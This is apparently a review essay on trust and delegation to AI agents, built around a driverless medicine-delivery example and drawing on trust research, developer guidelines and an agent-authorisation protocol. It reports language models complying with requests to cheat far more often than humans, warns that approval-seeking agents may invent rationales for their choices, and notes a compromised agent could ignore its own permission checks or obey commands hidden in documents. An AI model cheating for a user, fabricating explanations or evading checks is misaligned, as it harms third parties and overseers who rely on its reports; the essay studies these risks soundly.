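Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, build a whole definition on this idea. Many people would say that a trustee is trustworthy if it is disposed to do what others trust it to do. Smart and colleagues object that trustors sometimes expect things that are impossible or wrong for the trustee to do. In one of their examples, a terrorist counts on a driverless car to run down pedestrians. If the car pretends to agree and takes him to a police station, it seems trustworthy to the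 pedestrians but not to him. Smart and colleagues instead define being trustworthy as minimising the error in trustors' expectations. A trustee can do this by meeting an expectation or by correcting it. If the car refuses at once, neither the terrorist nor the pedestrians are left with a false expectation. (Deceiving him may still be the right thing to do, but for reasons other than trustworthiness.)

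In the medicine case, a vehicle without the reporting rule could tell the coordinator at the handover that it does not report cooling faults. This would help even if she had forgotten the rule, whereas an agreement covers only the duties someone thinks to propose. The vehicle cannot list everything it does not do, so it would need information about its own functions and about what people usually expect of a medicine carrier.

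The definition is too weak on its own. A vehicle that truthfully declined every job would leave no false expectations, but it would be useless to the coordinator. She needs a trustee that meets reasonable expectations and corrects the rest.

Refusing may also reduce people's trust in the trustee. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not a robot explained its refusal to help, but it recovered better over time when the robot explained. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction*, found no significant effect of explanations, but people trusted the robot more when they had more control over how to settle a conflict with it. The vehicle could follow both findings by explaining the problem and letting the coordinator decide what to do. Some loss of trust would be appropriate if the vehicle cannot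 do the job.

### Orders with and without reasons

A vehicle can judge whether to leave the ring road only if it has some information about the coordinator's reason for choosing that road. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) bases an argument about delegating work to AI agents on this point. The paper distinguishes cybernetic language, which gets someone to act, from epistemic language, which gives someone an understanding they can check. An order without a reason is purely cybernetic. The agent can carry it out exactly, but cannot tell whether a given departure would serve or defeat the order's purpose.

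One of his examples is a mobile app that AI systems built for him. When the text on a screen was too small, he told them that people had to be able to read that screen at a glance. An order to enlarge the text would have fixed one label, but the reason also applied to every later choice about the screen. Similarly, the coordinator could tell the vehicle that the medicine spoils above a certain temperature, that a patient needs it at three and that she has a spare dose. If the cooling failed, the vehicle could then work out that driving on was pointless and that a prompt warning would be useful.

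Lumbroso presents his own projects as illustrations, since the reports are his own and he did not try the same work with orders that gave no reasons. He also cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Steingut, Patall and Trimble of 23 experiments in which people received a reason along with a request. The reasons produced small to moderate improvements in engagement and performance, especially when they supported the person's autonomy. They also slightly lowered people's sense of their own competence. Lumbroso offers these findings as a parallel and does not claim that they apply to machines.

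The trustee also gives reasons to the trustor, but Lumbroso warns that an agent optimised for approval may write whatever rationale is likely to be approved, whether or not it had anything to do with the choice. Requiring an explanation does not prevent this, so he proposes that the agent also state the condition under which it would have chosen differently, which other people can test.

Suppose the vehicle reports that it took the ring road because that was faster, and that it would have taken the side streets if the delay had been longer than 40 minutes. A reader who has only this report should predict that a 50-minute delay would change the route. The tester then gives the same system the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the 50-minute delay, without showing it the report. If the route is the same both times, the stated condition may be made up. But the new run may also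 have lacked some information, or the system's behaviour may vary from run to run, so the tester should investigate a failed prediction.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers now publish documents on how their models should interpret requests. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on the scope of autonomy to its document, the Model Spec. Under this section, when a complex task could have serious side effects, the model and the user should agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. The model must stay within these limits and others that common sense would suggest. In the medicine case, such a scope might allow any paved road, cap tolls and require a call before anyone opens the box.

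In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. This is a cautious form of over help, in which the trustee offers information and the trustor decides whether to act on it. Anthropic also tells the model to be open about declining a task, and not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Smart and colleagues' definition supports this rule, because secretly poor work leaves the trustor with a false expectation.

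The constitution is more permissive than Lumbroso about orders given without reasons. A business that deploys Claude may give it an unexplained instruction, and Claude should generally follow it if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, as a new employee would. For instance, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, to avoid seeming to predict delays. Claude should be less willing to follow such instructions the more harm they could cause. This approach is practical because businesses will not explain every instruction, but it leaves Claude to guess the purpose, and a wrong guess could lead it to make the wrong exceptions.

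These documents describe how developers want models to behave, and experiments are needed to check whether they do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. In one, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When people told an agent to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40% of cases, while language models complied in about 58 to 98%, depending on the model. Warnings added to the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it, and a specific ban on cheating in the task worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

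The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for current models. But the experiment shows a limit to the levels of help, which all assume that the trustee should serve the trustor in some way. A trustee also needs to know its duties to other people, which may require it to refuse a clear request.

### When to depart from the request

Critical help is useful because the trustor gives her order before the trip and cannot foresee everything that will happen on it. If the ring road closes and another road is just as smooth, a trustee who insisted on the ring road would defeat her purpose. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such departures from her order to cause no real conflict, since the trustee means to help and the trustor usually welcomes the change, but they describe several ways a departure can still go wrong.

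The vehicle may disrupt a plan that it only partly knows. Suppose a nurse is waiting at a stop on the ring road to add a second box. If the vehicle takes the side streets, it will deliver the first box on time but miss the nurse. The coordinator may also know more than the vehicle about the result, such as how rough streets affect glass vials. In both cases the vehicle does harm even though it has understood the coordinator's goal correctly.

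A departure can also exceed the vehicle's authority even if it would succeed. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that a trustee is entitled to do something when both parties know the trustor has committed herself not to oppose it. The coordinator's silence about other roads probably entitles the vehicle to take one, because drivers choose their own roads every day, but her silence about who may open the box doesn't entitle it to choose who opens it. If a passer-by offers to carry the medicine past the accident on foot, the vehicle should refuse unless she agrees, however likely he is to reach the clinic in time.

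Within its authority, the vehicle can compare departing from the order immediately with asking first. Suppose that carrying out the literal order is now worth 0, and that a departure is worth 100 if the vehicle has read the situation correctly and −200 if it has not. If p is the probability that the vehicle is right, departing without asking is worth 100p − 200(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds. If the vehicle asks first and departs only with her approval, the value is 100p minus the loss from asking, assuming that she knows the right answer. Asking is therefore better whenever that loss is less than 200(1 − p). A vehicle that is 90% sure should still call her unless calling would cause a loss of more than 20, for example by making the medicine late.

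This favours asking in most cases where the coordinator can be reached, since a call takes a minute and a spoiled dose may leave a patient without treatment. Critical help without asking makes more sense when she can't be reached, when the delay would do more harm than a mistake, or when the choice is so routine that asking would waste her time. In one scenario in *Redefining User Expectations*, a museum robot detects a visitor's abnormal heart rate and calls an ambulance. Nobody asked it to, but almost any visitor would want the call, and a false alarm does much less harm than a missed emergency. It is much harder to justify a robot sending a lover of Picasso to see Michelangelo because the Picasso room is crowded, since it could mention the crowd and let her choose.

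## The case that machines need limits and records, not a view of their duties

A vehicle that decides for itself when to leave the ring road or call the coordinator has to interpret her wishes, and she cannot see how it does so. Defenders of the limits-and-records view would close the rough streets to the vehicle, log every road it takes, and hold the delivery company accountable for the result, rather than depend on the vehicle's interpretation.

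### The argument from reliance

The case for this view combines four premises:

- A machine can disappoint people but cannot betray them. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, apply Baier's distinction to robots. They hold that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm.
- A machine does not hold obligations. According to Wacquez and colleagues, a person who receives trust has a duty to honour it, and each party can make claims on the other. They think it would be incongruous to make such claims on a robot. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, add that an AI system may cause a harm but that its developers are ethically responsible.
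- Nobody can observe a machine's inner view directly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes this point about agency, which people have to infer from patterns of behaviour over time. Akintunde and colleagues likewise called finding an agent's true intentions an open problem.
- People can restrict what a machine does and keep proof of what it did. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a way to do both.

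If all four are true, it seems pointless to ask whether the vehicle understands its duties. It may even be harmful. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating AI systems as responsible lets developers avoid accountability. A hospital that blamed the vehicle for a spoiled dose might never ask why the company's staff had left out the reporting rule.

None of these writers makes the whole argument. Wacquez and colleagues do not propose permission limits, and Nelson does not discuss whether machines can betray anyone. The practical case for limits does not depend on the strict definition of betrayal, because a locked road stops the vehicle whatever its intentions are. One could dispute that definition, since a friend who carelessly reveals a secret may betray someone without meaning any harm.

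### Trust in the robot, its supplier and its behaviour

Some robotics researchers adopted a model from management research in which trust runs in one direction, and concluded that a robot's own capacity for trust is irrelevant. Wacquez and colleagues object that if we ignore the robot's intention, its understanding of the situation and its degree of autonomy, we are treating it as a reliable tool, which means we rely on it rather than trust it. They draw on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who held that when we rely on someone we remain the judge of their actions, whereas when we trust someone we let them be the judge of ours.

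A defender of limits and records can accept this and call the attitude reliance. But then the coordinator remains the judge, and she has to supply the judgement that she isn't leaving to the vehicle. She is free to watch it all day, since it has no claim to be left alone, as a trusted colleague could fairly ask to be. In the original case, however, she went back to her other work, and nobody was judging anything when the cooling failed.

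Wacquez and colleagues then look for common ground. People often apply social norms to robots, and may react to a robot that breaks them much as they would to a person. This is good evidence of what people expect from robots, but it does not show that a robot has an obligation to meet those expectations.

Duenser and Douglas describe another reply, the "duality of trust": people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. A person can do one without the other, as when an employee distrusts a company but has to use its software at work. In the medicine case, this reply places the obligation on the delivery company, as most people would. But the company's staff may know that medicine carriers must report cooling faults and still fail to program the vehicle to do so, which would leave the patient without a dose even though the hospital could hold someone responsible.

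A third reply is that a machine can have a duty in a functional sense, without feelings or a conscience, if it behaves as a committed party would. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines an intention as a commitment with five parts: a condition to bring about or maintain, a priority, a rule for how long it lasts, a rule for when it ends, and the kinds of behaviour that may serve it. The reporting rule fits this pattern because the condition is that the coordinator learns of any cooling fault, the commitment lasts from loading to handover, and calling her serves it. The commitment is dormant while the box is cold and becomes active when the temperature rises.

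This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it applies even if the vehicle cannot betray anyone and has no inner view that people can observe. The coordinator can warm the temperature sensor before the trip and see whether the vehicle calls her. If the system learned its behaviour from examples, one test would not be enough, because it might pass in the yard and fail on the road. If "a view of its duties" means only the information the vehicle uses to select its actions, the question is whether limits and records can replace that information.

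### A signed record of who authorised what

Nelson's protocol lets a person delegate authority without reference to the trustee's beliefs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but it is not itself a standard. Version 10, dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson submitted it independently, for information only, and works for Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol. Nine other drafts cite it, according to the IETF's *References to draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts*.

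In the protocol, the hospital is the user, the delivery company is the operator and the vehicle is the agent. The company presents its instructions for the vehicle along with a proposed scope, prohibitions and a time window. The coordinator reviews and signs these for the hospital. A public log then adds a timestamp, and the vehicle may not act until the log has confirmed the receipt.

The table lists the main fields. Several contain a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text.

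| Field | Content | In the medicine delivery |
|---|---|---|
| receiptId | A hash of the receipt's contents | Identifies this receipt in the log |
| schemaVersion | The version of the format | 1.0 |
| scope | Lists of allowed and denied actions, each with an operation and a resource | Drive on the ring road; open the compartment at the clinic |
| boundaries | At least one prohibition that the operator cannot override | Never drive on the harbour road |
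| timeWindow | Start and end of the authorisation | 1:30 to 3:30 |
| operatorInstructionsHash | A hash of the operator's instructions | Reveals whether the company changed them after the hospital signed |
| operatorInstructions | The instructions in plain text, which the operator may store elsewhere | "Keep the box cold and report any fault" |
| canonicalPayload | The signed contents in a standard form | Lets an auditor check the signature |
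| publicKey | The key for checking the user's signature | The hospital's key |
| signature | The user's digital signature | The hospital's authorisation |

Fourteen further fields are optional:

- modelCommitment and teeMeasurement tie the receipt to a particular AI model and to protected hardware. providerUpdatePolicyId identifies the policy for updates to the model.
- toolSchemaHash and toolOutputHash reveal changes to the agent's tools or to their output.
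- scopeSchema and discoveryMetadata record a scope that the operator derived from a trial run.
- trustedSources lists whose instructions may lead to an action, as a defence against commands hidden in documents that the agent reads.
- parentReceiptId and orchestratorSignature link a receipt to an earlier one when an agent passes on part of its task.
- authorityStateCommitment is a hash of the user's own roles and permissions, so a later check can detect that they have changed. reauthPolicy determines when the agent should seek fresh authorisation, and revocationRequired rules out offline checks.
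- metadata holds anything else, and software that does not recognise an entry must ignore it.

Before every action, the vehicle runs up to 15 checks. It first confirms that nobody has revoked the receipt, then checks the signature, the time window, the scope and the prohibitions. It also compares the company's current instructions with the hash. If any check fails, it must abandon the action and log the failure. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle unnoticed. Nelson concedes that someone could still cut off the end of the log or show different versions to different people, and recommends independent monitoring.

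The user can withdraw the authority by publishing a signed revocation in the same log. Nelson's May version recommends that the revocation reach every active verifier within 60 seconds. An action that could do damage must stop at once, a rule that suits deleting files better than driving in traffic.

The protocol has some flaws as printed. The check against reuse denies any receipt already seen in the same session, but the vehicle must present its receipt before every action, so it could never take a second action. Nelson's explanation mentions only simultaneous use, and a check limited to that would avoid the problem. Nelson also intends the default prohibitions to block writing, deleting and executing only for resources outside the allowed list, but as printed they block these operations for every resource. If sending a warning counts as writing, a vehicle with the default settings could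 not warn the coordinator even if warnings were on the allowed list.

A further check uses a score that starts at 100 and falls after suspicious events. With the default values in the May version, each detected attempt to smuggle in a command lowers the score by 0.8. This score alone would suspend the vehicle only after 113 such attempts, although other rules could hold up single actions much sooner.

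Enforcement matters more than any of these details, because the agent runs the checks itself and, if compromised, could ignore the results. Nelson therefore adds protected hardware and a block in the core of the operating system. Authproof reports that its prototype passes 1,305 tests, but the prototype only simulates the protected hardware. For the delivery vehicle, the limit would have to act on the steering and the compartment lock, outside the software that plans the trip.

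### The mandate that makes a system someone's agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives a record of authority a larger role. It treats a system as someone's agent only if that party holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that the party can revoke and that sets out what the system may do on the party's behalf. Under this definition, a system without a mandate is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from someone else.

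The delivery company owns the vehicle and can switch it off, but the hospital holds the mandate and can end the vehicle's authority to carry medicine on its behalf. While the mandate is in force, the vehicle's behaviour is answerable to the hospital. If nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible. Nelson's receipt could serve as evidence of a mandate because it records who authorised the vehicle, for what and until when.

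The mandate account goes further than the receipt because it also covers when an agent should act. An agent "owes a behavior" when an instruction comes from an authorised source, tells it to act, and calls for behaviour now. A standing rule does not meet the last condition, because it authorises later behaviour without commanding it at any particular moment. The coordinator's reporting rule is a standing rule, so when the cooling fails, nobody orders the vehicle to call, and it has to recognise for itself when to do so.

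*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also proposes that a system record why it was silent. An agent may consider a situation and choose to do nothing, or it may find nothing pressing enough to consider. The system would record these cases differently and let outsiders see the record when the consequences matter. A vehicle without the reporting rule would be silent for a third reason, because it would have no commitment to weigh against the temperature. Nelson's log contains the actions a vehicle took or requested, so it would look the same in all three cases.

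### The forbidden road and the missing report

A permission check runs when the vehicle requests an action, so if the vehicle never tries to send a warning, there is nothing to check. The table shows how this affects different failures in the medicine case.

| Failure | Does a permission limit prevent it? | What does the log contain? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle plans to take the forbidden harbour road | Yes | The denied request |
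| The vehicle sets off after the window has closed | Yes | The denied request |
| The company changes its instructions after the hospital has signed | It stops the vehicle from acting on them | The mismatch |
| The vehicle takes a permitted road that is too rough for glass vials | No | The road it took |
| The cooling fails and the vehicle sends no report | No | No entry for a report |
| The vehicle tries to report, but its scope leaves out reports | No, the limit causes it | The denied request |

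Nelson acknowledges that the actions a user authorises may not match what the user intends, which is the problem behind the rough road. The missing report is a different problem. No field in a receipt states an action the agent must perform, and the agent does not sign the receipt. The company's plain-text instructions may include the duty to report, but the check on those instructions only establishes that nobody has changed them, so a vehicle could pass it on every trip without ever reporting a fault.

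The record would still help afterward. If the signed instructions include the duty, a separate temperature log shows the fault, and the hospital received no call, the company can hardly deny the failure. But the hospital needs all three pieces of evidence, and by then the patient has already missed the dose.

Limits can even prevent a vehicle from doing its duty, as the last row shows. The May version of the protocol describes a trial run in which the agent works with made-up data while software records every operation it attempts. The software then drafts the list of allowed actions from these records. If the cooling doesn't fail during the trial, the draft won't include reporting a fault. The coordinator can add this action when she reviews the draft, if she thinks of it. Otherwise, even a vehicle that has the reporting rule will not be allowed to report the fault. It could ask her to authorise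 this one action, and the request would alert her, but the protocol makes such requests optional.

Whenever a check fails, the protocol gives the agent the safe alternative of doing nothing and writing a log entry. This is sensible for a program that might otherwise delete a database, but in the medicine case, doing nothing is the failure the hospital wants to prevent.

Defenders of limits and records have a good answer, which is to have an independent alarm report faults instead of the vehicle. The coordinator had to be 75% sure that the vehicle had the reporting rule for the delivery to be worthwhile. By the same calculation, an alarm that catches 75% of faults makes the delivery worthwhile even if the vehicle lacks the rule.

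The hospital could also make permission to drive depend on the vehicle sending temperature readings. Suppose each receipt lasts ten minutes and the coordinator signs the next one only after receiving a reading. A vehicle that sends no readings soon loses its authority to drive, and the coordinator can tell from the missing reading that something is wrong. However, she would have to sign several receipts on every trip, and Nelson warns that people may approve frequent requests without properly reviewing them. The hospital could have a program sign the receipts instead, but the program would then need its own reporting rule.

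Both methods work for a duty that someone has foreseen and a sensor can detect. An alarm on the cooling unit will not alert the coordinator if the clinic closes early or the box tips over. A vehicle given her reasons for the order might warn her of either. The hospital could have the company include those reasons in its instructions, and the signed receipt would prove they were included. The vehicle's software would still have to use them.

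## Does knowing one is trusted change what a person does?

People may act differently when they know someone is relying on them, while an alarm on a cooling unit works the same way whoever is relying on it. If the hospital coordinator sends the medicine with a courier instead of the vehicle, and tells him that she is relying on him and that a patient is waiting, he may drive more carefully or turn down a better-paid job that comes up on the way. If people do respond like this, a model that leaves out what the trustee believes about the trustor will predict the trustee's behaviour wrongly.

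The error could be large. In the earlier calculation, the coordinator was 0.8 certain that the courier would do the job, and delegating was worth 5.2. Suppose her words to him raise the 0.8 to 0.9. Her degree of trust is then about 0.77, and delegating is worth about 31. If she instead says nothing and phones him every ten minutes, and he takes this as distrust, suppose the 0.8 falls to 0.7. Her degree of trust is then about 0.6, and delegating is worth about −20. His skills and the route are the same in both cases.

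A defender of the judgement view can handle this by giving the coordinator a separate probability for each way of handing over the task. But to estimate those probabilities, she has to consider what the courier will conclude about her from each way of handing it over, so the model still has to include his beliefs.

Knowing that one is trusted is separate from knowing one's responsibilities. Most research on trusted people has measured their awareness of being trusted but has not tested what they know about their responsibilities.

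### Shops whose staff feel trusted

De Jong, Lee and colleagues define this awareness, or felt trust, as a trustee's belief that the trustor is willing to be vulnerable to them because the trustor has positive expectations of their intentions or behavior. This belief can be mistaken because it is about another person's attitude.

In *Trust that binds*, Salamon and Robinson (2008) measured felt trust in 88 shops of one retailer by asking employees how much management trusted them and averaging the answers within each shop. They also measured responsibility norms, the staff's shared expectation that they will take responsibility for how the shop does. Where staff felt more trusted, responsibility norms were stronger, and sales and customer service were better. The norms fully accounted for the statistical link between felt trust and sales.

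Deutsch Salamon (2003) had developed the idea in a doctoral thesis with the same main title, *Trust that binds*. The thesis used surveys of 3,683 employees at 88 sites across Canada and, a year later, 4,751. Sites where employees felt more trusted had less absenteeism, but felt trust had no relationship with shrinkage, the stock that a shop loses to theft, damage and error. Feeling trusted may therefore encourage people to do more for an employer without reducing every kind of loss.

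These results are about whether people know they are trusted. The measure of responsibility norms comes closer to whether they know their responsibilities, but it covers whether staff accept responsibility in general. A shop assistant may feel responsible for the shop's results and still not know whom to call when a freezer fails.

Managers may also have trusted the staff of some shops more because those shops were already doing well. Collecting data over time helps, since researchers can test whether felt trust predicts later performance or the other way round. But a third factor could still explain both, such as a good local manager who trusts the staff and organises the work well.

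### Bus drivers who feel proud and tired

Feeling trusted can also be a burden. Baer, Dhensa-Kahlon and colleagues (2015), in *Uneasy Lies the Head That Bears the Trust*, surveyed bus drivers at a London company about how trusted they felt. Six weeks later, they asked the same drivers about pride, workload, emotional exhaustion and worries about keeping a good reputation. The drivers' supervisors then rated their performance. Of the 1,195 employees who received the first survey, 219 had complete data at the end.

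Drivers who felt more trusted reported more pride, which was associated with less exhaustion. But they also reported heavier workloads and more worry about their reputations, both of which were associated with more exhaustion. The table gives the size of each path, in standard deviations, for a driver who feels one standard deviation more trusted.

| Path from felt trust | Effect on exhaustion | Effect on performance, through exhaustion |
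|---|---|---|
| Through pride | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Through workload | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Through worry about reputation | +0.04 | −0.01 |

The paths nearly cancel out. The total effect on exhaustion was −0.04 and the simple correlation between felt trust and performance was 0.07, neither of which was statistically significant. These totals could hide opposite effects, since feeling trusted may be helping some drivers and wearing out others. Pride did not protect drivers from the effects of a heavy workload, and it made worry about reputation more exhausting, perhaps because proud drivers had more to lose.

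The effect of feeling trusted is hard to separate from the effect of how supervisors expressed their trust. Supervisors asked trusted drivers to train new colleagues, cover missing shifts and arrange schedule swaps. A trusted driver might be tired because he had more to do, whether or not he felt trusted. Baer and colleagues also measured felt trust with statements such as "My supervisor lets me have significant influence over how I do my job", which concerns the driver's authority as much as the supervisor's attitude. They did not test whether the drivers knew their duties.

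This is a reason for trustors to express trust separately from assigning extra work. Baer and colleagues suggest that managers who give a trusted employee new responsibilities should take away other chores and explain that one bad result won't ruin a good reputation.

### How accurately people sense trust

A trustee's belief about being trusted can affect behaviour even when it is false, so a model that includes felt trust also has to allow for mistakes. Campagna, Dirks, Knight and colleagues examined how accurately leaders judge whether their employees trust them, at a state corrections department and a non-profit care provider. Miller (2020), in *Research*, a news report from Washington University in St. Louis, quotes Dirks as saying that leaders are "at best moderately accurate". Leaders assumed that the people they trusted also trusted them, and did not seem to rely on employees' words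 and gestures. The assumption was true often enough to make them somewhat accurate. Less accurate leaders tended to have more conflict.

These leaders were the trustees and their employees the trustors, the reverse of the roles in the shops and on the buses. The same shortcut could mislead the courier. If he has confidence in the coordinator, he may assume that she has confidence in him, when she sent him only because she had nobody else.

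De Jong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Felt trust*, found a similar pattern when they combined the results of earlier research. After correction for measurement error, felt trust correlated at 0.46 with the trustee's own trust in the other party, but at only 0.33 with how much the other party trusted the trustee. Squaring these correlations shows that felt trust shares about 21% of its variation with the first measure and 11% with the second.

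De Jong and colleagues reviewed 121 studies of felt trust and criticised most of them. About 79% were correlational and 19% were true experiments. Most of the experiments varied a possible cause of felt trust, such as a leader's behaviour in a written story, rather than felt trust itself. Many surveys used reworded versions of questionnaires originally written to measure trust. The review also advises against further use of some early scales, including the one from the study of 88 shops, because they can measure the trustor's behaviour instead of the trustee's belief about it.

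In the combined data, covering 31 samples and 8,819 people, felt trust correlated at 0.24 with task performance. When the trustor's actual trust was added to the same statistical model, the coefficient for felt trust fell to 0.07, while the one for actual trust was 0.51. This gives some support to the judgement view, because a supervisor who already has an opinion of an employee would learn little more about his performance by asking whether he feels trusted. But the gap is probably exaggerated. As de Jong and colleagues note, the same supervisors often rated both their trust in an employee and that employee's work, so a favourable general impression would raise both ratings.

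Felt trust was a better predictor of change-oriented behaviour, such as suggesting improvements. Its coefficient was 0.25, about the same as the 0.23 for the trustee's own trust in the other party. The review had too few data to compare felt trust with the trustor's actual trust. Of the behaviours reviewed, change-oriented behaviour is perhaps the closest to warning someone about a fault without being asked. If so, awareness of being trusted may be most useful where the trustee's instructions are incomplete, but none of this research tested that directly.

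### Trust that fulfils itself

*The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) calls a person trust responsive if she fulfils trust because she believes that the truster trusts her. Trust can then be self-fulfilling, because the trustee learns of the truster's confidence and acts as the truster expected.

To test this, they asked trusters how confident they were that the trustee would fulfil their trust. They gave trustees evidence about this confidence, asked them to estimate it, and checked whether those with higher estimates were more likely to fulfil trust. They used games with different payoffs to see whether the pattern held. They also tried to separate trust responsiveness from other reasons for behaving well, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, or a belief that the truster had been kind or was in need. They report strong trust responsiveness. According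 to the working-paper version, *Is trust self-fulfilling?*, the effect was stronger when trustees saw the truster as kind or needy.

Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) found in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* that people behaved in an untrustworthy way when they saw that others expected little of them. They take this as a sign of guilt aversion, meaning that people avoid letting others down but feel free to keep money when the other party expects nothing back.

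The evidence is mixed. A generous person may assume that everyone expects generosity, so her belief about what the truster expects may result from her plans rather than cause them. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing guilt aversion*, addressed this problem by telling players what their partners had said they expected. They found almost no relationship between this expectation and how much the players gave. Expectations therefore seem to affect some people in some settings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

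All these games measure or change trustees' awareness of being trusted, but none varies what trustees know about their responsibilities. The experimenters explain the rules to everyone, so each trustee can see which choice will help the truster. In ordinary delegation, a trustee may be willing to help but not know how.

### What control communicates

A trustee who is monitored or restricted may infer that the trustor expects the worst of him. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a game in which an agent had 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave him free to give any amount or require him to give at least 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

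Many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. In the version with a minimum of 10 points, agents gave about 17.5 points on average when controlled and about 23 when free. A purely selfish agent would instead give nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose the minimum. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when the principal did, which suggests that they were reacting to the principal's distrust and not just to the restriction.

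Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Control again made some people give less, but the loss usually did not outweigh what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something.

This matters for the limits-and-records view because a human courier may resent a tracker and do less than he would have done freely, while a locked road loses the hospital no goodwill when the trustee is a vehicle. Judging from the later experiments, the tracker will often be worth using anyway. The hospital could probably reduce the resentment by requiring a tracker for every delivery of medicine, so that no courier has to take it as the coordinator's opinion of him. That resembles the version in which the experimenters imposed the minimum, although an employee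 may still see a rule that covers everyone as a sign of distrust.

A courier can also learn about his duties from a tracker. If he sees a temperature sensor on the box, he learns that temperature matters. The agents in the game learned nothing about their task from being controlled, so the experiments show only how control affects willingness. Monitoring at work may also help people understand what their task requires.

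### Expectations or promises

People often keep promises to strangers they will never meet again. They may do so because they don't want to disappoint someone who is counting on them, or because they have given their word. The first explanation supports a model of delegation based on what the trustee believes the trustor expects, while the second supports one based on commitment, as Hawley's account of trust is.

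Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a two-player game. Player A can stay out, so that each player gets $5, or go in and let player B decide. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. A therefore gets $10 on average when B rolls.

Guilt aversion gives a simple rule for B's choice. Let b be B's estimate of how confident A is that he will roll, and let g be his sensitivity to guilt. If he takes the $14, he disappoints A by 10b on average. Taking the money is then worth 14 − 10gb to him, and rolling is worth 10. He therefore rolls if

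g × b ≥ 0.4

A person with g = 0.5 rolls only if he thinks A is at least 80% confident that he will. A person with g below 0.4 takes the money whatever A expects.

When B could send A a message before the game, 74% of As went in, up from 56%, and 67% of Bs chose to roll, up from 44%. Many of the messages were promises. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a promise raises A's confidence, that B knows this, and that B would then feel guiltier about taking the money.

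But the same result could occur if B simply dislikes breaking his word. If he dislikes it as much as losing an amount c, he keeps his promise whenever c is at least 4, whatever the value of b. A promise changes both b and c, so the experiment could not show which explanation was correct.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, switched players' partners to separate the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the other person's expectations. Players exchanged messages in pairs, and then half of them were given new partners. The players who had to decide knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partner. The new partners did not know about the switch, so those who had received a promise expected just as much as the original partners did, even though the deciding player had promised them nothing. About three quarters of the people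 who had made a promise kept it when they stayed with the same partner. Just over half made the same choice for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. Expectations were similar in both cases, so the difference must come from having made the promise oneself.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, kept the promise fixed and changed what its recipient could expect, by varying the reliability of a random device that the outcome depended on. People were more likely to keep a promise when they knew that the recipient had reason to expect more. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that expectations matter, but only to someone who has made a promise.

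This fits Vanberg's result and may help explain why studies of expectations alone had mixed results. It favours the agreement view for human trustees. The coordinator would do best to ask the courier to agree to make the delivery, and then make sure he knows how much she is counting on him. If she only hopes he will realise this, she is relying on the weaker of the two motives.

None of the three experiments tested knowledge of responsibilities, because every player knew exactly what a promise to roll required. A courier who promises to "look after the medicine" may be just as determined to keep his word, but still drive on with a broken cooling unit because he doesn't know that his promise includes keeping the medicine cold.

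### When an AI hands people the task

In all the research so far, the trustor was a person. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, came closest to testing awareness with a machine as the trustor. Their AI sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. One part classified each image, and another estimated whether a person would classify it correctly. The AI delegated an image when it rated the person more likely than itself to be right.

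The experiment had 196 participants, each of whom classified 20 images, in one of three groups:

- The informed group received images that the AI had selected for people, and knew that it was deciding which images to pass on.
- The uninformed group received images from the same selection, but did not know about the AI.
- The control group received images drawn at random from the whole test set.

| | Informed | Uninformed | Control |
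|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Both groups with delegated images did much better than the control group. But the control group had different images, so this comparison shows only that the AI was good at choosing images that suit people. The AI would have got 60% of the delegated images right. It delegated roughly a sixth of the test set, judging from Hemmer and colleagues' accuracy figures. This raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 80.0%, from 75.8% for the AI alone.

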